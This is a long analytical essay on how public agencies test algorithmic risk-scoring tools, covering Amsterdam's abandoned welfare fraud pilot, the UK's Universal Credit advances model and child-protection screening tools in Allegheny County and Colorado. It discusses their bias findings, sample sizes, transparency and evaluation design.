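In May 2022 the city first ran the model on live data, in a shadow test using applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications the model flagged. By the city's measure, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

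The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the other direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the city could not have known whether the model made things better or worse.

The team then changed the model by reweighting its training data, a standard technique that makes some past cases count more than others. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. The weight of a case is the share of cases from its group, times the share with its label, divided by the share with both. In an invented set of 1,000 files, in which 60 per cent of non-Western applicants and 47 per cent of Western ones are labelled "investigation-worthy", the weights are as follows.

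| | Files | Weight | Files after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 150 | 0.83 | 125 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 100 | 1.25 | 125 |
| Western, worth investigating | 350 | 1.07 | 375 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 400 | 0.94 | 375 |

After weighting, half of each group has the label, so treating nationality, or a proxy for it, as a sign of a faulty application no longer improves the model's predictions. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these four directions. The results looked good, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look.

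Reweighting did not help other groups and left some worse off. The city had corrected only for nationality, and men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting widened that gap. The city later acknowledged that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially.

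Ionescu and colleagues ran simulations that help explain such side effects. They generated 3,000 artificial datasets in which 7 to 14 per cent of people had some condition, and trained models with and without reweighting. Reweighting made the groups' results more alike, partly by missing more cases in the group where the condition was more common. When that group was a minority, the models missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 of its members, while overall accuracy hardly changed. In medicine, the study's intended application, this harms the people whose illness goes undetected. In a fraud check, reweighting instead harms the group with fewer faulty applications in the training data, because the model flags its members more readily.

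Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, wrote to officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The city tested for bias on one characteristic at a time, and each characteristic added to a combination leaves fewer people to test on.

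### The Participatieraad's advice to stop

The strongest opposition came from the people the city meant to use the model on. The Participatieraad, or client council, advised the city on welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Officials first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to end the experiment.

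It had three main objections, according to Openresearch.amsterdam. The model still used year of birth at the time, which the members considered discriminatory. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Finally, they thought processing so many people's data was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. That estimate roughly fits the city's other figures. Caseworkers flag 7 per cent of applications and fewer than half of the investigations find anything, which suggests that about 3 per cent of applications are faulty.

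The city removed age and several other variables and continued with the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the members would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group and they feared another scandal like the one over childcare benefits. But proportionality was a reasonable objection, and removing variables did not address it. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project.

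City council members heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. The Participatieraad no longer exists because the city council repealed the ordinance that established it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

### The 2023 pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023. The register entry gives its dates as April to July, the city's later account as April to August, and Lighthouse Reports as June to August. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

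The city had decided in advance to test mainly whether the model was free of bias and whether it selected applications better than caseworkers did. Neither the register entry nor the Lighthouse analysis mentions a numerical threshold for passing either test. The Swedish breast screening trial, by contrast, set the largest acceptable increase in interval cancers before it began.

Accounts also differ on how the city compared the model with its staff. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says in its methodology that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, which ruled out a direct comparison. The register entry supports Lighthouse Reports' account, since it describes employees checking an application after the model has labelled it. If that account is right, the city could only compare the pilot with caseworkers'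 earlier results, and a change in who applied could have distorted the comparison.

The model did badly on both tests, according to Lighthouse Reports. It was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers were biased in the same directions, whereas the first model had been biased in the opposite ones.

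The difference between the share of training cases worth investigating and the share of ordinary applications worth investigating can explain the excess of flags. If half of the training cases were worth investigating, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 meant a 56 per cent chance that a similar case was worth investigating, or odds of about 1.27 to 1. Among ordinary applications, perhaps 7 per cent are worth investigating, so the odds start at 0.07 to 0.93 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a chance of only 9 per cent. To flag only applications that were more likely than not to be worth investigating, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93.

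Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. But a higher threshold would have selected a different set of people, so the city would have had to repeat its bias tests. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have corrected for a difference between groups that existed in the old investigations but not among new applicants, which would have pushed the scores too far the other way. The published results aren't enough to confirm this.

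The city's account is much more favorable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Some of the conflict may come from different ways of counting. For example, if 52 of 100 flags by caseworkers are wrong and 75 of 150 flags by a model are wrong, the model has a slightly smaller share of wrong flags, but 23 more people face a needless investigation. The Lighthouse analysis deserves more weight because it rests on detailed results for each group. However, its journalists had to trust the city's calculations, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier figures when it re-ran parts of its work.

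### What 1,600 applications could show

Whether the bias in the pilot was real or due to chance depends on the number of people in each group. To detect a difference between two wrongful-flag rates, p₁ and p₂, an agency needs about this many sound applications in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent when there is no difference, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 per cent (known as 80 per cent power). For rates of 10 and 13 per cent, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 in each group. That makes 3,540 sound applications, more than twice as many as the whole pilot had.

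The table is generous to Amsterdam. It assumes that all 1,600 applications were sound and that they split evenly into two groups of 800.

| Wrongful-flag rates | Needed in each group | Chance of detection with 800 in each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12.2% | 3,200 | 29% |
| 10% and 13% | 1,770 | 47% |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 86% |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | over 99% |

The pilot was therefore large enough to detect a bias as strong as the first model's, which almost doubled the risk for people with a non-Western nationality, but it would probably have missed a difference of three percentage points. Uneven groups lower the chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 13 per cent, to a little over a third if one group has 400 people and the other 1,200.

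The 22 per cent gap between women and men could be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 per cent, with the same ratio, it would arise by chance only about one time in 30. Lighthouse Reports also obtained results for eight characteristics, and eight independent tests would raise at least one false alarm about a third of the time, even if the model were fair. These tests were not independent, because three of the characteristics were different age limits. Lighthouse Reports could therefore be right that the wrongful flags fell unevenly, and the city could also be right that it could not tell whether the model discriminated.

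De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in between 3,800 and 6,400 more applications, depending on which dates for the pilot are correct. That is probably enough to compare men with women, but it would not have settled de Zwart's point about combinations of characteristics. If migrant women made up a tenth of applicants, the city would have needed about 17,700 sound applications, or 11 pilots of the same size, to get 1,770 from migrant women.

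The pilot also probably produced too little data to test whether the model found more faulty applications than caseworkers did. At the caseworkers' usual rate, 1,600 applications yield about 112 flags. Distinguishing a selection method that is right 45 per cent of the time from one that is right 55 per cent of the time requires about 390 investigated files per method.

Investigators decided which flags were right, and their judgement may have been biased too, which a bigger sample would not have fixed. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, fewer of those applicants would count as wrongly flagged, and the model would seem biased against the Dutch. The city could have checked for this through blind verification of a sample of files, with names and nationalities removed.

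### How the project ended and what that proves

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city stop. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. The team could not establish with certainty that the model did not discriminate, which was a condition for continuing. In April 2024 the council agreed not to extend the pilot or develop the model further.

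No pilot could have met that condition, since a finite sample cannot prove that two rates are identical. The city could have decided beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate and then tested whether the real gap was smaller. If the true rate was 10 per cent in both groups, the city would have needed about 1,570 sound applications from each to rule out a disadvantage of three percentage points for one of them.

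The city estimated it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The first figure is rough because existing teams did much of the work. If the city had saved the projected €2.4 million a year, the project would have paid for itself in under three months. IJmker and a colleague thought the money might have been better spent on staff to talk to residents in person.

The pilot arguably did its job. Laboratory tests had indicated that the model would be more accurate and treat people equally, but the pilot contradicted both findings, and the city stopped within months. DUO, by contrast, used its biased risk profile for more than ten years. De Koning had wanted to see whether the model would work, not insist that it must, and the city was willing to accept a disappointing answer. This is a good argument for trying a system on real cases before adopting it, but a weaker one for letting the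 model's flags have consequences so soon. After reweighting the data, the city could have run a second shadow test on new applications, which would probably have revealed the excess of flags before anyone was investigated because of them.

Others think the city should never have started the pilot. De Zwart said Amsterdam had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participatieraad, said her group had opposed the pilot because of the risk that the system would discriminate. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security. It argues that data about past offenders reflect old injustices that no technical correction can fully remove, and that profiling directs suspicion at people because they resemble others, regardless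 of what they have done themselves. The Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit would allow such profiling, but only under strict conditions.

The pilot's results are not enough to choose between a ban and strict conditions, because one badly calibrated model is weak evidence of what a better one could do. The objection about necessity is stronger, and the city could have examined it without a pilot. It knew in 2022 that few applications were faulty, and it could have compared the model with simpler ways of preventing debt, such as helping applicants complete their forms correctly. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. People it flagged by mistake would receive an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

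Opponents of the model find it harder to say what should replace it. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to them was also a decision, and that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied equally to the caseworkers. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said her group had always maintained this. Amsterdam had promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. The problem also exists outside Amsterdam. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports that an internal analysis at UWV, the national employee insurance agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often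 and more harshly.

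## The UK's live tests of models for Universal Credit

Amsterdam dropped its welfare model within months of trying it on real applications, but the UK has used one since May 2022. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses it to select requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. An advance is a loan to cover bills until the first payment arrives, and it cannot exceed that payment. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

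The department has good reason to look for fraud. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments of Universal Credit in 2025–26 at £6.7 billion, or 8.5 per cent of spending on the benefit, mostly because of fraud. The auditor qualified the department's accounts for the 38th year. Advances became easy to abuse once people could apply online. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that a 2020 audit counted some 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

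### What the caseworker sees

The model scores each request by the probability that it is fraudulent. If the score exceeds a threshold, the department pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker, who reviews the available information and approves or refuses the request. The caseworker doesn't see the score or know that the model selected the request. The department also mixes in requests that the model rated low-risk, so a caseworker can't assume that every request is suspicious.

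This blind check is a better design than Amsterdam's, where files arrived with the model's flag. It protects against automation bias but falls short of double verification because only one person checks. If the caseworker refuses a request, the claimant can appeal or ask again, and their Universal Credit claim does not automatically end. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department used to make claimants attend an appointment before it paid an advance, so the new process is probably easier for most people.

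People the model flags have to find and supply extra evidence. If the caseworker then approves the request, the median delay is one day. That figure excludes people whom a caseworker wrongly refused, and it doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

### Three times better than chance

The department justifies the model partly by its effectiveness. According to DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, caseworkers refuse requests flagged by the model at 2.9 times the rate of randomly selected ones.

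The value of that result depends on how many requests the model flags. If it flags 1 per cent of them, it finds only 2.9 per cent of the fraud that caseworkers would find by reviewing every request. The department withheld the scale of use from its transparency record in December 2025, but its published figures on age allow an upper limit to be calculated. The model was 49.24 times as likely to flag applicants aged 66 and over as those aged 35 to 44. Since it can't have flagged more than 100 per cent of the older group, it flagged at most about 2 per cent of the younger one. Applying the same reasoning to the other age groups shows that it flagged at most about 4 per cent of all requests. If the random sample is representative of all requests, the model found at most about 12 per cent of the fraud that a full review would find.

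The savings are correspondingly small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's top official, told MPs that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the savings at £4.4 million, or about £630 a refusal, and reports that the department had no estimate of what the model cost to build and run. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that such limited gains raise questions about proportionality.

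Schofield answered that the department's controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud. He put the annual loss on advances at between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap, so the loss may not have fallen. He acknowledged that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. But it sends a random sample of requests to caseworkers to assess the model, and it could publish the share they refuse.

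### What the fairness assessment compared

For each group of applicants, the department calculated how often the model flagged a request and how often a caseworker refused a flagged one. It then divided each rate by a comparison group's rate, and called a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25 "notable". The last column of this table is the product of the two published ratios, which shows how often a group's requests were flagged by the model and then refused, relative to the comparison group.

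| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flags that led to refusal | Refusals per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
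| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The figures for people aged 66 and over may be unreliable because this group made only 0.1 per cent of the requests. The result for those aged 55 to 65 is more worrying, because the model flagged them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but its flags were right only 58 per cent as often. DWP conceded that the model was working less effectively than expected for some age groups.

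The department considers a result good if both ratios are on the same side of 1, which is a lenient test. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1. But the model flagged couples nearly as often as single people, and those flags led to a fifth as many refusals. A model that was accurate for couples would have flagged far fewer of them.

The model's results for non-UK nationals fail the department's test. Flags on them were about as accurate as flags on UK nationals, which is one reasonable standard of equal treatment, but non-UK nationals were roughly 2.3 times as likely to be flagged wrongly. That gap is larger than the one that led Amsterdam to rework its first model.

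In all these figures, a refusal counts as proof that the flag was right, so if a caseworker wrongly refuses an honest applicant, the mistake is recorded as a success for the model.

### What the department left untested

British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, religion and disability, but the department tested only age. Its data on the other eight come mainly from an optional questionnaire, and it analyses a characteristic only if at least 70 per cent of the people concerned have answered. Too few of the people whom the model flagged had done so. The department used the figures on illness and couples to understand the model better, but warned against treating them as stand-ins for disability or marriage. It couldn't test combinations of protected characteristics either.

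The 70 per cent rule is defensible, since people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But it leaves the department unable to say whether the model treats, for example, Black and white applicants equally. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The Dutch student finance case suggests that a statistics office could solve this by linking the records and returning only the totals.

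Despite these gaps, the department judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model. Its reasons were that a person makes every decision, the delay is short, the model beats random selection, and the two ratios agreed for couples and people with an illness. It promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis. Retraining is a sensible response to the figures on age and nationality, but the department could have paused the model in the meantime. The model's direct savings were less than £5 million in three years, so a pause would have cost little, though some fraudsters might have noticed.

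### How the results became public

The department said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* that it had no plans to publish details of the algorithms it was using in trials on advances. It also withheld a fairness analysis it carried out in early 2024, arguing that publication would make the model less effective. In its annual report, it said only that the results raised no "immediate concerns". Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* objected that this gave Parliament nothing to scrutinise.

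The charity then obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, asked the department to share its results. The committee had concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The department briefed the MPs in private in June and published the new assessment in July.

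The transparency record followed in December 2025, with 17 fields withheld under an exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention. In July 2026 the department sent the committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the committee published on 3 September, according to the catalogue entry for DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

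### The models still in testing

The advances model is the first of several. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported pilots of similar models for people who live together, self-employment, savings and housing. By October 2025 the National Audit Office listed three models in development since 2022–23, for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings and financial assets. A fourth was meant to help staff find and correct fraud and error in Universal Credit claims. The department expected to decide during 2025–26 whether to put these models into service. It cites Denmark, which it says has about 100 such models, as an example of what is possible.

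The Targeted Case Review looks for errors in existing claims, so it affects the regular income of far more people than a check on advances does. According to the National Audit Office, a claim is first selected by simple rules or at random. An agent then looks through it and gives the claimant two weeks to provide evidence. If the claimant misses the deadline, the department may suspend their benefit. Otherwise the agent interviews them by telephone, arranges corrections to any wrong payments, and refers suspected fraud to investigators. Agents from TP, a contractor, do some of the reviews but must pass decisions on entitlement to civil servants.

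Between 2022–23 and 2024–25, agents completed 1.15 million reviews. In 2024–25 they found errors in 20 per cent of cases, below the expected 24 per cent. The department's annual fraud statistics, which are based on a random sample, show errors in 24 per cent of cases, so targeting looks worse than chance. The department replies that the statistics count errors as small as 10p, while the reviews are meant to find large ones. According to its own equality analysis, targeting raises the share of claims found to have errors by about 12 percentage points. The fairest comparison is between targeted claims and those chosen at random for review, as long as agents apply the same standard to both.

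A model could improve on the rules, and the department could test this quickly. It could randomly choose whether the rules or the model selects each claim for review, without telling agents which method was used. By the formula used for Amsterdam's pilot, about 1,680 reviews per method would be enough to distinguish a 20 per cent success rate from a 24 per cent one. Agents completed about 3,700 reviews each working day in 2024–25, so the test would use less than one day's capacity, although gathering the evidence would take weeks. The same comparison within a group that makes up 5 per cent of claimants would require about 67,000 reviews, or 18 working days' worth. Unlike Amsterdam, the department has enough claimants to test fairness reliably.

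In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. In the answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the rates. Because of the word "directly", the answer doesn't cover the advances model, which sends requests to a caseworker rather than an investigator. It also wouldn't cover a model that selected claims for a Targeted Case Review, even if the agent then passed some of them to the fraud team.

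### Who checks from outside

The National Audit Office, which is independent of government, has made the department's results easier to find and understand. It interviewed officials, read unpublished papers and pointed out the disparities affecting older people and non-UK nationals. But it relied on the department's own analysis of the model's performance and fairness instead of running new tests. The Public Accounts Committee has less technical expertise but more political weight. Its pressure helped get the 2025 assessment published, though it can't order the department to stop using a model.

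Another outside check shows how secrecy can weaken an inspection. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, looked into claims that the advances model discriminated by nationality. Its staff visited the department and saw classified information. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepted that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and concluded that EU citizens with protected rights face no increased risk of disadvantage.

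The first finding does not establish the second, because a model can disadvantage a group without using nationality or origin, as the Dutch student grant profile did. In the British department's own figures, its model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. The IMA may have seen evidence that the figures for EU citizens are different, or that the department has since fixed the problem, but outsiders cannot check because the details are classified. The IMA also relied on the department's transparency record and the National Audit Office's work for assurance. Both rest largely on the department's own analysis, so they add less evidence than two independent sources would.

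The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 adds a formal reviewer for a different tool. The Act lets the department require banks to provide information that helps it verify whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit. Previously, the department needed reasonable grounds to suspect fraud before it could demand bank data. Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers* (2026) dates the new powers to December 2025 and reports that the Public Accounts Committee will keep monitoring how the department uses them.

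While the legislation was still before Parliament, the National Audit Office described its main safeguards. The minister must issue a code of practice and appoint an independent person to review how the department uses the bank checks. The legislation also limits what banks may share. These provisions met some of the concerns that the data protection regulator had raised about an earlier bill.

With access to individual files, the reviewer could do valuable work by measuring how often banks' reports are misleading. A bank can report that an account holds more than a benefit allows, but the money may belong to a relative, much as a deposit in South Africa may not be income. But the minister whose department uses the powers also chooses the reviewer, so the appointment is less independent than one by Parliament would be. The role also covers only the bank checks, so the advances model and the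 models in testing have no equivalent reviewer.

### What secrecy protects

The department argues that fraudsters could use the information it withholds, and it is right about some of it. Someone who knew which details raise a score, and by how much, could adjust a false claim to stay below the threshold. Amsterdam did not face this risk when it released its code, because it had already abandoned its model.

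The argument for secrecy is much weaker for results. A fraudster gains nothing from learning that the model is less accurate for people over 55, or what it costs to run. The department once said that publishing a fairness analysis would undermine the model, but it published one in July 2025 and still called the model effective that December. It could keep the inputs and the threshold secret and still release the number of requests flagged, the share refused in each group, the share refused in the random sample and the cost.

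*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, makes the most forceful criticism. It estimates that the model scored about a million people in a year, and accuses the department of going to court to keep details of its data risks secret. It also reports disparities in several of the pilot tools, based on internal documents. Selman's criticism is procedural. She sees a risk of departments "marking their own homework". Someone whose freedom of information request is refused can complain and have the refusal reviewed, but nobody can do the same when a department leaves fields blank in a transparency record.

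The department also replies that a person always decides. This does protect people who request advances, since the caseworker decides without the score. But the caseworker decides only whether to pay, not who has to produce extra evidence. If the model selects too many older people, even caseworkers who make no mistakes can only approve those requests a day late.

### When a test stops being a pilot

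A pilot should end in a decision about whether to use the model, but the department has published no criteria for passing. Three of its models had been in development or testing for about three years when the National Audit Office reported on them. At an earlier hearing, officials admitted that their AI was biased but said it was still in the early stages of learning, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*. That excuse is fair for a short trial on a few claims, but it becomes less convincing each year, especially if claimants have to respond when the model selects their claims.

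There is a reasonable case for open-ended testing. Fraudsters change their methods, so a model that passed in 2023 may fail in 2026, and a fixed end date could force a decision too early. In its October 2026 report, *DWP's approach to innovation*, the National Audit Office approved of the department's habit of piloting and refining ideas before expanding them, but wanted it to apply good practice more consistently.

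The Targeted Case Review shows the problem that habit can cause. Using an approach it called "test and learn", the department expanded the review from seven agents at one site in February 2022 to 3,100 agents at 25 sites by April 2024. The expected success rate fell from 34 per cent in the first year to 24 per cent in the third, and the actual rate fell short every time. Savings were above target overall, so expansion may have been the right choice. But a programme never reaches a point at which it could fail if it grows step by step while its managers lower the expected success rate.

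For a model, the department could fix that point in advance by publishing the number of claims, the end date, the success rate the model must beat and the largest gap between groups that the department will accept. It might have good reason to extend a test once, for instance if too few older people had applied. If it keeps using the model after that without announcing a decision, it has in practice adopted the model and should publish the same fairness results and transparency record as for the advances model.

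## Randomised trials in child protection and bail decisions

The British department measures its advances model against random selection. This shows how well the model picks cases, but an agency also needs to know whether its officials decide better with the AI than without it, since they may misread or ignore an accurate score. Comparing results before and after the agency introduces the AI is a poor way to find out, because a new manager, extra staff or easier cases could also explain an improvement.

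A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides which cases get the AI. A new manager or an easier run of cases then affects cases with and without the AI about equally. Any remaining difference between the two groups is due to the AI or luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck would plausibly produce.

### Allegheny County's tool, adopted without a trial

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate certain reports of child abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, hotline staff use the tool to help decide whether to send an investigator. It uses child protection, court, jail and birth records to predict how likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years, and shows staff a score from 1 to 20. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan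 (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that a score above 17 normally makes an investigation the default, which only a supervisor can override. The county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) says investigators never see the score, so it can't prejudice their conclusions about the family.

The county commissioned an outside evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was fully in use with about 34,000 reported afterwards and looked for a break in the monthly trends. After the change, a larger share of investigated children were found to need further action, though this gain shrank over time, and did so faster for Black children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate.

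But the county had changed other procedures at the same time. It had required a home visit before deciding on any household with a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. Hotline staff, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began to recommend decisions. The number of children in these reports also rose, from about 1,600 to 1,900 a month. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore refer to the effect of the tool "and associated policies", and nobody can tell how much of it came from the score.

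Rittenhouse and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether the gap between Black and white children changed. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Afterwards that gap shrank by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months shrank by about half, or 1.7 points. This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because changes that affect both groups equally do not alter the gap. For removals, the researchers also used a comparison group of abuse reports that the county must always investigate, since the tool could not influence the decision to investigate them.

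They write that, to their knowledge, no other change in procedure coincided with the tool, but the 2019 evaluation contradicts this. The abuse reports don't solve that problem, because the home-visit rule, like the tool, applied only to reports on which staff had a choice. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also lead the research programme behind tools of this kind, so a replication by others would be welcome.

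Both evaluations measure decisions by what the agency did next, such as opening a case or removing a child. If the agency removes children from poor families too readily, a tool that predicts removals will look accurate. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* cites a United Nations report that found more than 75 per cent of child removals in the United States were based on neglect allegations, many of which arose from conditions such as unstable housing.

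### The Colorado trial

A large Colorado county tested a similar tool in a randomised trial covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Grimon and Mills, who designed the trial, judged its results in *Better Together?* (2025) by hospital records, which the agency does not control.

In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and they choose about 30 per cent. The first time a household came up, the computer randomly assigned it to one of two groups. For one group, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score after the team had heard the report read aloud. For the other, the screen showed no score. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Grimon and Mills contrast this with another agency's trial, which randomised by day and team, so families with many reports were likely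 to get a score eventually.

The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years. A child who scored 15 had a 14 per cent chance of removal, and a child who scored 20 had a 48 per cent chance. Most of the model's predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection. The model used neither race nor the new allegation, which only the team knew. The team did not have to consult the score or follow it.

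| Hospital visits or admissions per child | Without score | Change with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of the six results meets that standard. The best-known finding is a 21 per cent fall in injury admissions, but given its standard error, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 43 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. However, all six outcomes improved, and the p-value for the improvement in an index combining them was 0.046. Grimon and Mills had named the six outcomes before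 the trial but not the way of combining them, so this result is a little less reliable than a fully planned one. On balance, the score probably reduced harm, by an uncertain amount.

The evidence on differences between groups is weaker. Without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. With it, these gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller, but the reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but Grimon and Mills withdrew it after tracing it to a problem with a software command.

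They also report that, without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and that this gap nearly vanished when teams had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children, so it would be unwise to expect a change that large elsewhere.

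### What the staff did with the score

Teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it, but they did not follow it. They investigated as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. They did, however, choose differently among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and on 6 per cent when it had not. Children the teams chose not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm later, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising families who did not need a visit.

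The teams' notes suggest a possible explanation. When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history, so they could consider how the new report fitted into it. The benefits appeared almost entirely in complicated cases, which supports this idea. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded staff to think about the family's past.

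In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on history. Only outcomes can show whether that reason reflects sound judgement or is a convenient excuse.

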